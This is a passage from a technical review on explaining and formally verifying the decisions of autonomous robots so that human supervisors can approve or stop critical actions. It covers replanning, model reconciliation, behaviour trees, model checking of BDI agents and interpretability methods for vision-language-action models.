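2. It adds a new fact to the model, which becomes true only when Tom loads pallet 2, and makes this fact part of the goal.
3. The same planner solves the changed problem.
4. The interface shows the old and new plans side by side, with their costs.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) specifies that this comparison should contain the actions that stayed the same, those the planner removed, those it added and the difference in cost. In the warehouse, the cost is the plan's total duration.

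| Requirement | What the planner does | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| None | Jerry delivers both pallets | 20.003 |
| Tom loads pallet 2 | Tom and Jerry deliver one pallet each | 23.502 |
| Tom prepares shelf 4 | Tom prepares it, but neither robot uses it | 23.004 |
| Tom prepares shelf 4, and this helps reach the goal | Tom puts pallet 1 on shelf 4, then picks it up again | 29.003 |

Using Tom for pallet 2 would take about 3.5 time units longer, which answers the question. But the method can produce a useless answer, as the requests about shelf 4 show. The planner can satisfy the requirement with a pointless action, or add a detour to give that action a purpose.

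Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni encountered a similar problem in *Explainable Planning* (2017). When they required a planner to use a rover it had left out, it added unnecessary actions to an otherwise unchanged plan. When they required the rover to achieve one of the goals, the planner found no plan. Replanning didn't show why, so the researchers had to look for the reason in the model. The rover couldn't reach the place where it would collect soil data, and the only suitable camera was on another rover.

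Suppose the arm's plan to cut pipe 14 takes 22 minutes and the best plan that leaves the pipe alone takes 31. A supervisor with doubts about valve 3 may accept the extra nine minutes. Giving both times is more useful than saying that the planner chose the fastest plan, because the supervisor can see how much time refusing the cut would add. However, both times come from the same model, so if the model wrongly represents the second route as clear, replanning will not reveal the mistake.

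The comparison also takes time. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions about 12 planning problems, and the median increase in planning time was below four seconds for every problem. However, one question added 117 seconds, and the planner found no answer to 86 questions within its limit of three minutes (six for one problem). It failed most often when it had to leave out an action (30 of 120 cases), the type of question people had asked most. After such a failure, a supervisor would not know whether the action was unavoidable or the planner had run out of time. With a veto window of about a minute, the robot should calculate the likely alternatives before it sends the message.

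On the harder problems, many of the requirements added in response to questions led the planner to find a better plan than the original within the same time limit. Planners often cannot search every possibility, so a supervisor who asks "why not?" may find an improvement.

### Model reconciliation

A plan can look wrong to a supervisor who lacks a fact that the planner has. Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed explaining such plans by comparing the robot's model with the person's version of it, an approach called model reconciliation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation in this approach as an update to the person's version, after which the robot's best plan is also the best one in the person's version.

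Suppose the supervisor thinks the gap beside pipe 14 is wide enough for the arm. Cutting the pipe then seems unnecessary:

| Plan | Robot's model | Supervisor's picture | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut pipe 14 | 22 min | 22 min | 22 min |
| Go round | Impossible | 10 min | Impossible |

The supervisor may also not know that the saw has a new blade and that the tray holds five litres, but neither fact affects which plan is best. The software compares the robot's model with the supervisor's, tries possible updates to the supervisor's model, and selects the smallest set that makes cutting the best plan in that model. One message is enough here: "The gap is 38 centimetres wide, and the gripper needs 45." *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes such an explanation as reducing the cost difference between the expected plan and the robot's plan, which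 here falls from 12 minutes to zero.

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan the person already expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) calls this explicable planning. The robot looks for a plan that, in the person's model, is about as good as the one they would have chosen. This could make the arm easier to supervise, but it wouldn't help if the expected route were too narrow.

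To calculate the difference between the robot's model and the supervisor's, the software needs a description of what the supervisor believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers this unrealistic for assistive robots, because people would find it cumbersome to describe their whole mental model. It instead uses a language model to predict the difference from the person's question and the robot's data. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) learns about the person's model through a dialogue, assuming that both sides communicate perfectly and truthfully. Neither method suits a supervisor who has 30 seconds to decide and no reason to ask a question.

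A more basic problem is that model reconciliation treats the robot's model as correct. It selects the facts that will make the plan look right to the person. If the supervisor and the software both assume that line 3 is empty, the message will not mention it because their models already agree. The supervisor then loses the chance to connect that assumption with the night shift's warning about valve 3. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) points out that explanations can also work in the other direction, with the user adding constraints to the planner's model. Approval requests for critical actions need to support this too, and should always include the assumptions that would make the action dangerous if false.

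### Behaviour trees

Many robots select their next action with a behaviour tree instead of a BDI agent or a general planner. A behaviour tree is a diagram of actions and conditions that also works as a program. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020), computer game programmers invented behaviour trees, and roboticists adopted them later.

The nodes at the ends of a behavior tree's branches either check a condition or carry out an action, and the nodes above them determine the order in which they run. A sequence node runs its children in order and fails if any child fails. A fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds. The root sends an activation signal, called a tick, at regular intervals, and each node that receives it returns "success", "failure" or "running".

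A tree for the arm could look like this while it waits for the supervisor:

```
Fallback: clear path to tank                RUNNING
  Sequence: go round                        FAILURE
    Condition: gap is at least 45 cm        FAILURE
    Action: drive round                     (no tick)
  Sequence: cut pipe 14                     RUNNING
    Condition: line 3 is empty              SUCCESS
    Action: clamp pipe                      SUCCESS
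    Action: wait for approval               RUNNING
    Action: cut                             (no tick)
```

Software produces an explanation by following the running nodes down from the root. These show the current action and its purpose: the arm is waiting for approval to cut pipe 14 to clear a path to the tank. The successful condition earlier in the same sequence shows why the cut is possible, and the failed branch above it shows why the arm isn't going round. The next action in the sequence shows what will happen if the supervisor approves.

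The tick also keeps checking the conditions during the cut. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021) explains that a sequence node continues to tick its earlier children while a later one is running. If a sensor detects liquid and "line 3 is empty" changes to failure, the cutting action no longer receives ticks. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) states that a node stops executing when it no longer receives ticks. The condition in the supervisor's message would therefore also stop the saw, although real cutting equipment would still need a separate runtime monitor.

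Recent systems combine behaviour trees with language models. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to interpret a person's request, while the tree controls which behaviour runs and continuously updates the status of its nodes. A display could show those statuses directly, without relying on the language model to describe what the robot is doing.

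A behaviour tree provides less information than a BDI agent's log in some respects. The order of the branches can express a preference, such as going round before cutting, but the tree need not contain the reason for it. A node's label may also overstate what its code checks. For example, a node labelled "Line 3 is empty" may check only one gauge. If an action node runs a neural controller, the tree shows that the controller is active but not why it moves the saw as it does.

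### Explaining schedules for a Mars rover

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has developed explanation tools for the people who plan the Perseverance rover's work on Mars. These planners list activities and their constraints, and a program called Copilot arranges the activities into a schedule. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that explains why an activity did not fit into the schedule.

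Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. Crosscheck therefore reruns the scheduler with only part of the list, halving the search range each time, until it finds the earliest point in the list at which a given activity no longer fits. It then looks for the smallest group of conflicting constraints.

As an invented example, suppose an hour of drilling must happen between 10:00 and 12:00, must follow an imaging activity that ends at 11:30, and needs the rover's arm, which is free from 09:00 to 13:00. Each constraint alone leaves enough time, but the first two together leave only 30 minutes. Crosscheck would report those two constraints, but not the arm's availability. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest conflicting group with more than three constraints.

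Agrawal and colleagues tested the tool in weekly sessions with science planners, its intended users. In most cases, the planners could identify the necessary change from a short note on the failed activity. However, terms such as "valid intervals" were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background, and users had to know how Copilot works to understand everything on the screen. They concluded that new users would need in-depth training. Their paper, written before the rover landed, contains no measurements of how often users found the right change or how long it took them. After the landing in February 2021, the mission used Copilot and Crosscheck in daily operations.

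People using Crosscheck can change a schedule before the rover carries it out. Making such changes became harder when some scheduling moved to the rover. Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain that earlier rovers followed conservative schedules because operators could not predict exactly how much time and energy each activity would need. The onboard planner adjusts the schedule as conditions change. JPL began developing it in 2016 and put it into operation on 5 October 2023.

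*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the onboard planner had run for more than 700 Martian days, and that the rover revised its schedule an average of 16 times a day. Operators therefore approve activities and constraints in advance, not each revision. According to a JPL presentation (2025), they need to see how the software translates their plans, predict its behaviour reasonably well, and analyse what happened on board. The rover mission is the clearest example here of operators using explicit plans and explanations in a real mission, but it concerns planning over hours and days, so it provides little evidence about a supervisor who has to stop a saw within a minute.

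### Which reasons people prefer

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people from academic institutions about a kitchen robot. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher. It goes to the dishwasher first, without the cups, because the door is closed and the robot can't open the door while holding anything.

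Participants reported how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Participants also rated how useful they found six types of explanation, shown here with invented examples for the arm.

| Content | Example for the arm | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Key facts behind the action | "Pipe 14 blocks the only route, and line 3 is empty." | 4.38 |
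| Key facts and an unnecessary action | The same, plus "Afterwards, the saw will return to its holder." | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | The key facts, plus the blade type, tray level and battery charge | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | A list of all the steps the arm plans to take | 3.34 |
| Overall goal | "I am clearing a path to the tank." | 1.59 |
| Action only | "I am going to cut pipe 14." | 1.53 |

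Luckcuck and colleagues cite two other small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned a goal. One of these found that, for some actions, it was better to give the conditions that made them possible. These results may conflict with the kitchen survey less than they seem. The survey described each task to the participants, so stating only the overall goal told them little. The paper on the 38-person study also suggests that people may have preferred the goal-based explanations because they were longer and more detailed.

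Wang and colleagues used their results to design a program that decides when a BDI agent should explain itself. It stores a list of actions that people expect to follow each other. If the next action isn't on the list, the agent explains it, then adds it to the list. This reduces unnecessary messages in a kitchen, but it would be dangerous for the arm. After explaining its first cut, the arm would treat similar cuts as expected and make them without explanation. An expected cut can also be wrong, as when the supervisor and the software share the false belief that a full pipe is empty.

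Winikoff tested full explanations, shorter contrastive ones and no explanation on 104 people, using written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When participants compared the two types directly, they preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, the full version in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

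One contrastive explanation may have been unpopular because it explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, and so left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants who had never considered tossing it would have learned little.

Explanations did not clearly increase trust compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. The lower confidence was undesirable because the systems in the study were trustworthy. These studies asked people what they liked, understood or trusted, but did not measure whether an explanation helped anyone refuse a wrong action.

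### Handwritten plans, long logs and technical language

An explicit decision-maker can consider only what its engineers put into it. If the plan for cutting a pipe contains no condition about valve 3, the agent will not check the valve, and the explanation will not mention it. The explanation is still faithful, since the valve played no part in the decision. A supervisor may notice the omission, but it is harder to spot than a false statement on the screen.

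Writing the plans and models also takes expert work. Barták (2026), in *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning*, argues that symbolic models can still contribute to trustworthy AI but that obtaining them is the crucial problem, and proposes research into software that would construct them automatically. Such software would leave engineers less to write, but someone would still need to check that the resulting conditions are the right ones.

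Complete logs become too long to read. An agent that runs its cycle ten times a second and tests 20 conditions each time would record 720,000 results an hour. Engineers can store only the changes, but a supervisor still needs software to select the relevant entries, and it can leave out the one that matters, as in the case of two pipes on the same line. The display should let the supervisor open the full list of conditions for the proposed action, even if the first message shows only two or three.

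The log entries also need translating into ordinary English. Luckcuck and colleagues note that some methods for answering "why" rely on debugging tools, so their explanations may suit software developers better than other users. In Winikoff's study, software selected the reasons, but a person rewrote them in plain language. Engineers can do this in advance by writing a sentence for each condition, with blanks for the pipe number and the sensor reading. A language model could produce more natural text, but it might add a reason that isn't in the log. For a critical action, fixed sentences are safer because each one corresponds to a condition the program tested.

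## Proving properties of the decision logic before deployment

Engineers can use a log to explain decisions an agent has already made. They can also prove, before the robot starts work, that its agent will never make certain decisions, so the supervisor has less to watch. Suppose they prove that the arm's agent never cuts without approval, and never cuts a pipe unless it believes the line is empty. The supervisor still has to judge whether the line really is empty, but doesn't have to check that the software took this into account.

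This could save time on every request. If it cut the handling time in the earlier four-arm example from 1.5 minutes to one, the average wait would fall from 2.25 minutes to 40 seconds.

### How a model checker examines an agent

Model checking, which examines every possible run, can work on a program itself or on a simplified model of it. For agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen, engineers can use a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF checks the same program code that the robot will later run, and that it does so offline, so it doesn't slow the robot down. Engineers supply three things:

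- the agent's program, with its plans and starting beliefs
- a verification environment, which replaces the sensors, motors and people, and gives the agent random combinations of the inputs it could receive, such as "gauge 3 reads zero" or "the supervisor approves"
- a property, which is a logical statement that must hold in every run

AJPF runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine. Whenever the environment makes a random choice, AJPF saves the current state, follows one option to its end, then goes back and follows the other. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that the underlying tool also uses state matching to reduce the number of states it explores. If a run reaches a state that the checker has already examined, the checker doesn't explore what follows again.

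If a run breaks the property, the checker reports that run as a counterexample. The arm's plan in the previous section has a flaw of this kind. It tests whether the line is empty before the agent adopts the plan, but never repeats the test. A counterexample might look like this:

```
Property: the agent cuts pipe 14 only if it believes line 3 is empty

1  belief   line 3 is empty
2  adopt    cut_pipe(14)
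3  act      move_saw_to(14)
4  act      clamp(14)
5  act      request_approval(14)
6  input    gauge 3 rises; agent drops the belief "line 3 is empty"
7  input    supervisor approves
8  act      cut(14)                      PROPERTY VIOLATED
```

Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because it happens only if the pressure rises during the wait. Engineers could fix it by giving the cut its own plan that tests the line again after approval. They could then rerun the checker.

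The new proof would depend on how the verification environment models time. The satellite checks in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* treat reasoning as instantaneous, so inputs change only when the agent acts. Under that assumption, nothing can change between the second test and the start of the cut, but on a real arm the pressure could still rise in that instant.

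### Properties about beliefs and intentions

AJPF's properties use temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time, with extra operators for the contents of a BDI agent:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| ◇ p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| B p | The agent believes p |
| G p | The agent has p as a goal |
| I p | The agent has p as a goal and has selected a plan for it |
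| A p | The agent's most recent action was p |

A property for the arm could combine beliefs and intentions:

□ ( B leak → ◇ ( I saw_withdrawn ∨ B saw_withdrawn ) )

The arrow means "implies" and ∨ means "or". Whenever the agent believes there is a leak, it will eventually intend to withdraw the saw or believe the saw is already withdrawn. *Practical Verification* reports a successful check of a similar property for a simulated rescue robot. If the robot believes a person is trapped at some location, it will eventually intend to free that person or believe the person is free.

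Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating properties into natural language so that people without a background in logic can check them against the requirements. The translation has to be exact. "The arm withdraws the saw if there is a leak" would be misleading, because ◇ sets no deadline and the property covers only the intention to withdraw the saw, not the withdrawal itself. An agent that waited an hour before forming the intention would still satisfy the property.

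### What the proof covers

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used AJPF to check a small safety agent for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Conventional navigation software drives the robot, and the agent stops it if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. The agent has only one plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

When the agent gains the belief "too close", it sends a stop command and then adds the belief "stopped". The researchers proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

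The plan itself adds the belief "stopped", so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The proof also doesn't cover the 5-centimetre threshold, because that is in separate code that converts laser readings into beliefs. If a programmer had typed 0.5 centimetres by mistake, AJPF would have given the same result. The evidence that the robot really stops comes from laboratory tests, in which Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into its path and it stopped every time.

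This limit is deliberate. *Practical Verification* replaces the claim that nothing bad ever happens with the narrower claim that the agent never believes something bad is happening. Engineers can then add assumptions about the world to reach stronger conclusions. For a rescue robot searching a three-by-three grid, the researchers proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that it would find the person, they had to assume that the sensors and motors worked correctly and that the person stayed still.

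For the arm, a proof about the agent's choice would leave several important questions open:

| Statement | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent orders the cut only if it believes line 3 is empty | Yes |
| Line 3 is empty | No, because the gauge may be stuck or valve 3 may leak |
| A zero reading produces the correct belief | No, because separate code converts readings into beliefs |
| The saw cuts pipe 14 and not pipe 15 | No, because a separate controller guides the saw |
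| The agent orders the saw to stop within two seconds of a leak | No, because AJPF doesn't handle explicit time limits |

The approval request should therefore highlight the beliefs on which the proof depends. For example, "Line 3 judged empty from gauge 3 only" shows the supervisor what still needs checking. A general label such as "formally verified" could lead the supervisor to think someone has already checked the pipe.

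### Vehicle convoys and satellites

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to a convoy in which a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. To join, a vehicle asks the leader for permission, its driver changes lane, and the software then takes over the speed and finally the steering. The researchers proved several properties of the agent in a following vehicle, including:

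- If it never believes the leader has agreed, it never starts the lane change.
- If it never believes it has changed lane, it never switches on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, it never switches on automatic steering.

In simplified notation, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", the lane-change property is:

□ ( G join ∧ ¬B agreed ) → □ ¬A change_lane

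AJPF took about 12 hours to check some of the properties. The researchers also wanted the agent to keep the convoy safe during a short message delay and dissolve it if communication did not recover. When they added procedures for these two situations, AJPF could no longer verify any property, so they left both procedures out of the verified program, even though a driver would particularly want a guarantee for those situations.

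*Practical Verification* reports state counts and running times for a satellite agent that had to move to the middle of a line of satellites. Each of its three thrusters had two fuel lines, so the agent could switch to the other if one broke.

| Failures included in the check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Thruster x can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of the three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

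These times are for different properties. With one thruster that could fail, the researchers proved that the satellite would eventually believe it was in position, provided that planning, movement and the switch of fuel line all worked. With three, they proved only that it would eventually believe either that it was in position or that a thruster was broken. Checking the stronger property for all three would have taken too long.

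The checks also found mistakes that simulation and physical testing had missed. For example, the agent had no suitable plan for when a thruster it had repaired reported another fault, so the researchers added plans for such cases.

Researchers have also checked agents against rules written for people. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* gives 23 example properties based on the rules of the air and good flying practice. Under one of these rules, two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. For an agent, this could become "whenever the agent believes an aircraft is approaching head-on, it turns right". The proof would again depend on the agent detecting the other aircraft.

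### How the number of cases grows

Each new yes-or-no belief can double the number of combinations that the checker has to examine. In the satellite check with three unreliable thrusters, AJPF examined about 3.5 states per second. At that speed, and with one state for each combination of beliefs, the times would be:

| Yes-or-no beliefs | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 minutes |
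| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | About 10 years |

The real number may be smaller, because some combinations never occur, or larger, because the same beliefs can arise at different points in a plan. The satellite figures come from a laptop used more than ten years ago, but a computer twice as fast can handle only one more belief in the same time.

Engineers often limit the inputs to make a check possible. They should report those limits with the result, since a proof that assumes only thruster x can fail provides no assurance about what happens if thruster y fails.

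Newer tools have the same problem. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) checked the decision logic of three warehouse robots, written in another agent language. When they increased deliveries per robot from one to three, the number of states rose from 1,799 to 45,743, and the total time from under two minutes to more than seven hours. Most of that time went into building the model rather than checking it.

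Yang and Holvoet also describe a faster search for errors. It checks each robot alone, then checks the three together with one delivery each, in every combination. This took 25 minutes for the largest case. An error found this way shows that the full system is faulty, but finding none doesn't prove it safe, because an error might appear only when one robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first.

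Checking a translation of the program can be much faster than checking the program itself. Yang and Holvoet cite an earlier comparison in which AJPF took nine hours to check a property that SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, checked in 65 seconds. But translation can introduce mistakes. Kamali and colleagues argue that certification requires checking the actual agent program, so they accepted AJPF's slower speed.

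Another option is statistical model checking, which simulates a sample of runs instead of examining them all. It can handle larger systems but provides weaker evidence. *AS2FM* (2025) applies it to robots that use ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. If a property holds in 3,000 independent random runs, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. That may be enough for moving a camera, but not for controlling an arm that will make thousands of irreversible cuts.

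### Properties that mix probability, time and belief

A supervisor may want a stronger guarantee than AJPF can provide, such as "if liquid reaches the tray, there is at least a 99% chance that within two seconds the agent will believe there is a leak and intend to withdraw the saw". To check this, a tool would have to track the agent's beliefs and intentions, measure time, and use the probability of each sensor reading.

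Kamali and colleagues checked timing separately. They built a simplified model of a leader and three following vehicles by hand and checked it with Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems. Uppaal took less than three seconds to check properties such as whether a vehicle that joins the convoy does so within 50 to 90 seconds. They could separate timing because none of their requirements put a time limit on a belief. For example, they might require a vehicle to finish within five seconds and to believe it had started, but not to form that belief within five seconds. The leak property does set such a limit, so their method wouldn't cover it. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added a model of the road space that each vehicle needs.

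Other researchers have combined beliefs with probability. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes automatically translating an agent into a model for PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The agent could query this model while running to compare the likely consequences of its choices. Yang and Holvoet's method accepts a probability of success for each action. These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities engineers supply, and the probability of a rare fault, such as a stuck gauge, is hard to estimate.

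### Do 100,000 rules stay transparent?

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raised the problem of scale in a 2014 interview with the computer scientist Michael Fisher, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. He suggested that a system of 200 logical rules might be more transparent than a Bayes net (a network of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but asked whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each. He pointed out that people can at least use a Bayes net to find the probability of a particular statement, which they can't necessarily do with a system of rules.

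Fisher replied that high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but that "proof/analysis mechanisms do not scale so well". Fisher's solution was to keep the agent small, leave detailed work such as planning to other components, and have the agent choose among the options those components produce. Fisher also hoped that a good logical language could reduce 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100.

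Later work strongly supports Fisher's point about proofs. Adding two procedures made AJPF fail in the convoy study, and adding two deliveries per robot increased the time for a check from two minutes to seven hours.

There is less evidence that large sets of rules stay transparent. Winikoff's finding that contrastive explanations stay short suggests that a single decision can remain easy to explain in a large program. A supervisor can also answer Muehlhauser's question about what a BDI agent believes, because the agent stores its beliefs explicitly. But explaining one decision doesn't show how all the rules will interact. The satellite agent's plans were short and readable, yet its programmers overlooked several combinations of events until the model checker found them. The number of pairs of rules that might interact grows from 4,950 in a set of 100 rules to about 5 billion in a set of 100,000,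 where a supervisor could read any rule without knowing what the whole set would do next.

The comparison with a Bayes net also leaves out neural controllers, the alternative that matters most for many robots. Each node in a typical Bayes net stands for a named variable, such as "valve 3 is open", but the numbers inside a neural controller usually have no such labels. Even a large set of rules may therefore be much easier to inspect than a neural controller.

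Engineers have followed Fisher's advice to keep the verified part small. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), AJPF checks only the high-level decision-making component, against guarantees written for it. Benjumea and colleagues reduced their safety agent to a single plan. A small verified part makes proofs practical, but it moves other decisions into software that the proof doesn't cover. If the arm's agent only checks for approval and an empty line, engineers can probably verify it quickly. A separate planner would then decide whether to cut pipe 14 or go round it, and the supervisor would still have to judge whether the cut was necessary.

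## Why neural controllers are hard to trace

Logs and proofs cover the decisions that engineers wrote as explicit rules. In many robots, a vision-language-action model (VLA) makes the other decisions. Engineers can record every number inside a VLA, but they need experiments to find out which of them determine a movement.

### From camera image to movement

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers then train this model to imitate recordings of expert robot control. Each recording contains images, an instruction and the movements that followed, but not the expert's reasons for those movements.

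Suppose a VLA controls the pipe-cutting arm and receives the instruction "cut pipe 14". The steps below follow π0.5, a widely studied open-source VLA that *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

1. Encoders turn the images and the instruction into tokens, each of which is a long list of numbers.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers using information from other tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations.
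3. A smaller transformer, the action expert, starts with a batch of random movements.
4. The action expert refines the batch in ten rounds, drawing on the activations from step 2, until the random numbers have become usable movements.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the batch, takes new images and starts again.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied a version in which each batch contains 50 movements. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The original OpenVLA instead produces the seven numbers one at a time, choosing each from 256 possible values, much as a language model chooses words.

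The model never has to form the statement "line 3 is empty" or test whether it is true. The movement towards pipe 14 might depend on the pressure gauge in the picture, the paint on the pipe, or the correct pipe usually having been on the left in training. All three would produce the same seven numbers. Some VLAs write text before they move, but the text does not necessarily match what caused the movement.

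Reading the activations directly is impractical. For a run of 30 steps, Lei and colleagues record 1,024 numbers for every combination of step, layer (18), refinement round (10) and movement (10), which comes to about 55 million numbers from the action expert alone. Unlike the conditions in a BDI agent's log, these numbers have no names.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates one fact from the activations in one layer. To build a probe for whether the clamp is closed, engineers would record the activations at thousands of moments and label each moment "closed" or "open". Software then finds the weights w and the constant b that make this formula fit the labels best:

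estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Here z₁ to zₙ are the activations. The VLA itself does not change. If the estimates are also right on new runs, the layer contains information about the clamp.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on all 33 sets of activations from OpenVLA as it put bowls on a plate in simulation. The probes predicted facts such as "bowl grasped" and "bowl on plate" with over 90% accuracy in most layers. However, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these facts were much easier to predict because the robot always used the same plate and most other objects never moved.

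A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that estimated how much of a task π0.5 still had to do. Its R² was 0.95, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The researchers then replaced the object named in the instruction, for example asking for an apple while the images still showed the robot moving a pear. The robot was making no progress on the task in the new instruction, but the estimate hardly changed. The probe had probably relied on the images alone.

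A new probe, trained on examples with swapped instructions, did respond to the swap, but its R² fell to 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the activations that their original probe read, to try to make the model act as if it were further along. The change had no effect beyond the first layer, and the movements did not become more like those of a later stage. The model contained information about progress but did not seem to use it in the form the probe had found.

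The arm supervisor's display might be right in every test and still read "cut 60% complete" when the saw is halfway through pipe 15.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without labels, so it can find things that nobody thought to label for a probe. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) explains that single activations are hard to interpret because one number may help to represent several things. The autoencoder is a separate network that represents the activations with a larger set of features, very few of which are active at once. In that paper, it has 2,048 features, keeps the 64 strongest, and learns by trying to rebuild the original activations from them. Researchers then check when each feature is active and try to name it.

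Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and linked their features to 79 concepts, such as "open", "push" and "bowl". Linking a feature to a concept did not show that the robot needed that feature. Switching off a single feature made no difference to success in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model. The researchers think several features often carry the same information.

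The researchers also found that an accurate reconstruction can leave out information the robot needs. One type of autoencoder averaged the activations over all 50 movements in a batch. It reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when the researchers put its reconstruction back into the model. Averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and handling it. An engineer who checked only the 95% figure could have used this autoencoder for a supervisor's display.

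### Replacing activations from one run with those from another

To find out what determines a movement, researchers have to change something inside the model and watch what the robot does. Grant and colleagues did this on a large scale, with five VLAs, a control model that takes no instructions, and more than 420,000 runs across all their experiments. Their main test had four steps:

1. The robot completes task A, and the researchers record its activations.
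2. The same model receives the images and instruction for task B, in a different scene.
3. At every time step, the researchers overwrite some of its activations with those from task A.
4. They compare the resulting movements with normal runs of A and B.

If the activations represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the robot should apply it to the objects in the new scene. If they represented a path to a location, the robot should repeat task A's movement whatever objects were there. π0.5 repeated task A's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. Two other models did so only about half the time.

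| Model | Runs | Followed task A, leaving out near-ties | Followed task A, counting near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8%* |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%* |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| ACT (control) | 10 | 0% | not reported |

*From fewer runs, and with a different measure of movement.

A near-tie is a movement that resembled both tasks about equally. The table shows that the result is solid for π0.5 and much less so for X-VLA and GR00T. ACT adds little evidence because the replacement had no effect on it. When the researchers inserted random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5, it favoured task A in 45.5% of 200 runs, which is about chance. This suggests that the content of the activations mattered, not just the disturbance.

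Even for π0.5, the 99.6% is weaker evidence about normal decisions than it looks. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, so almost nothing from the new scene could still affect the movement, and one would expect a rate near 100%. They report in an appendix that this replacement reproduces the recorded movement exactly if the random starting numbers also match. The result does show that those late activations contain a movement to a particular place, not a goal that the robot could apply to a new scene.

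Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower figure to the way the model mixes its vision-language and movement layers. However, they were able to replace only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, which may also have lowered the figure.

The researchers repeated the test on a real arm after training π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When they replaced activations with ones from a block-stacking run, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they used activations from a toy run and the instruction was to stack blocks, the arm moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs. In the other 8, it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. When they replaced no activations, the arm never did the task it had not been told to do in 49 runs.

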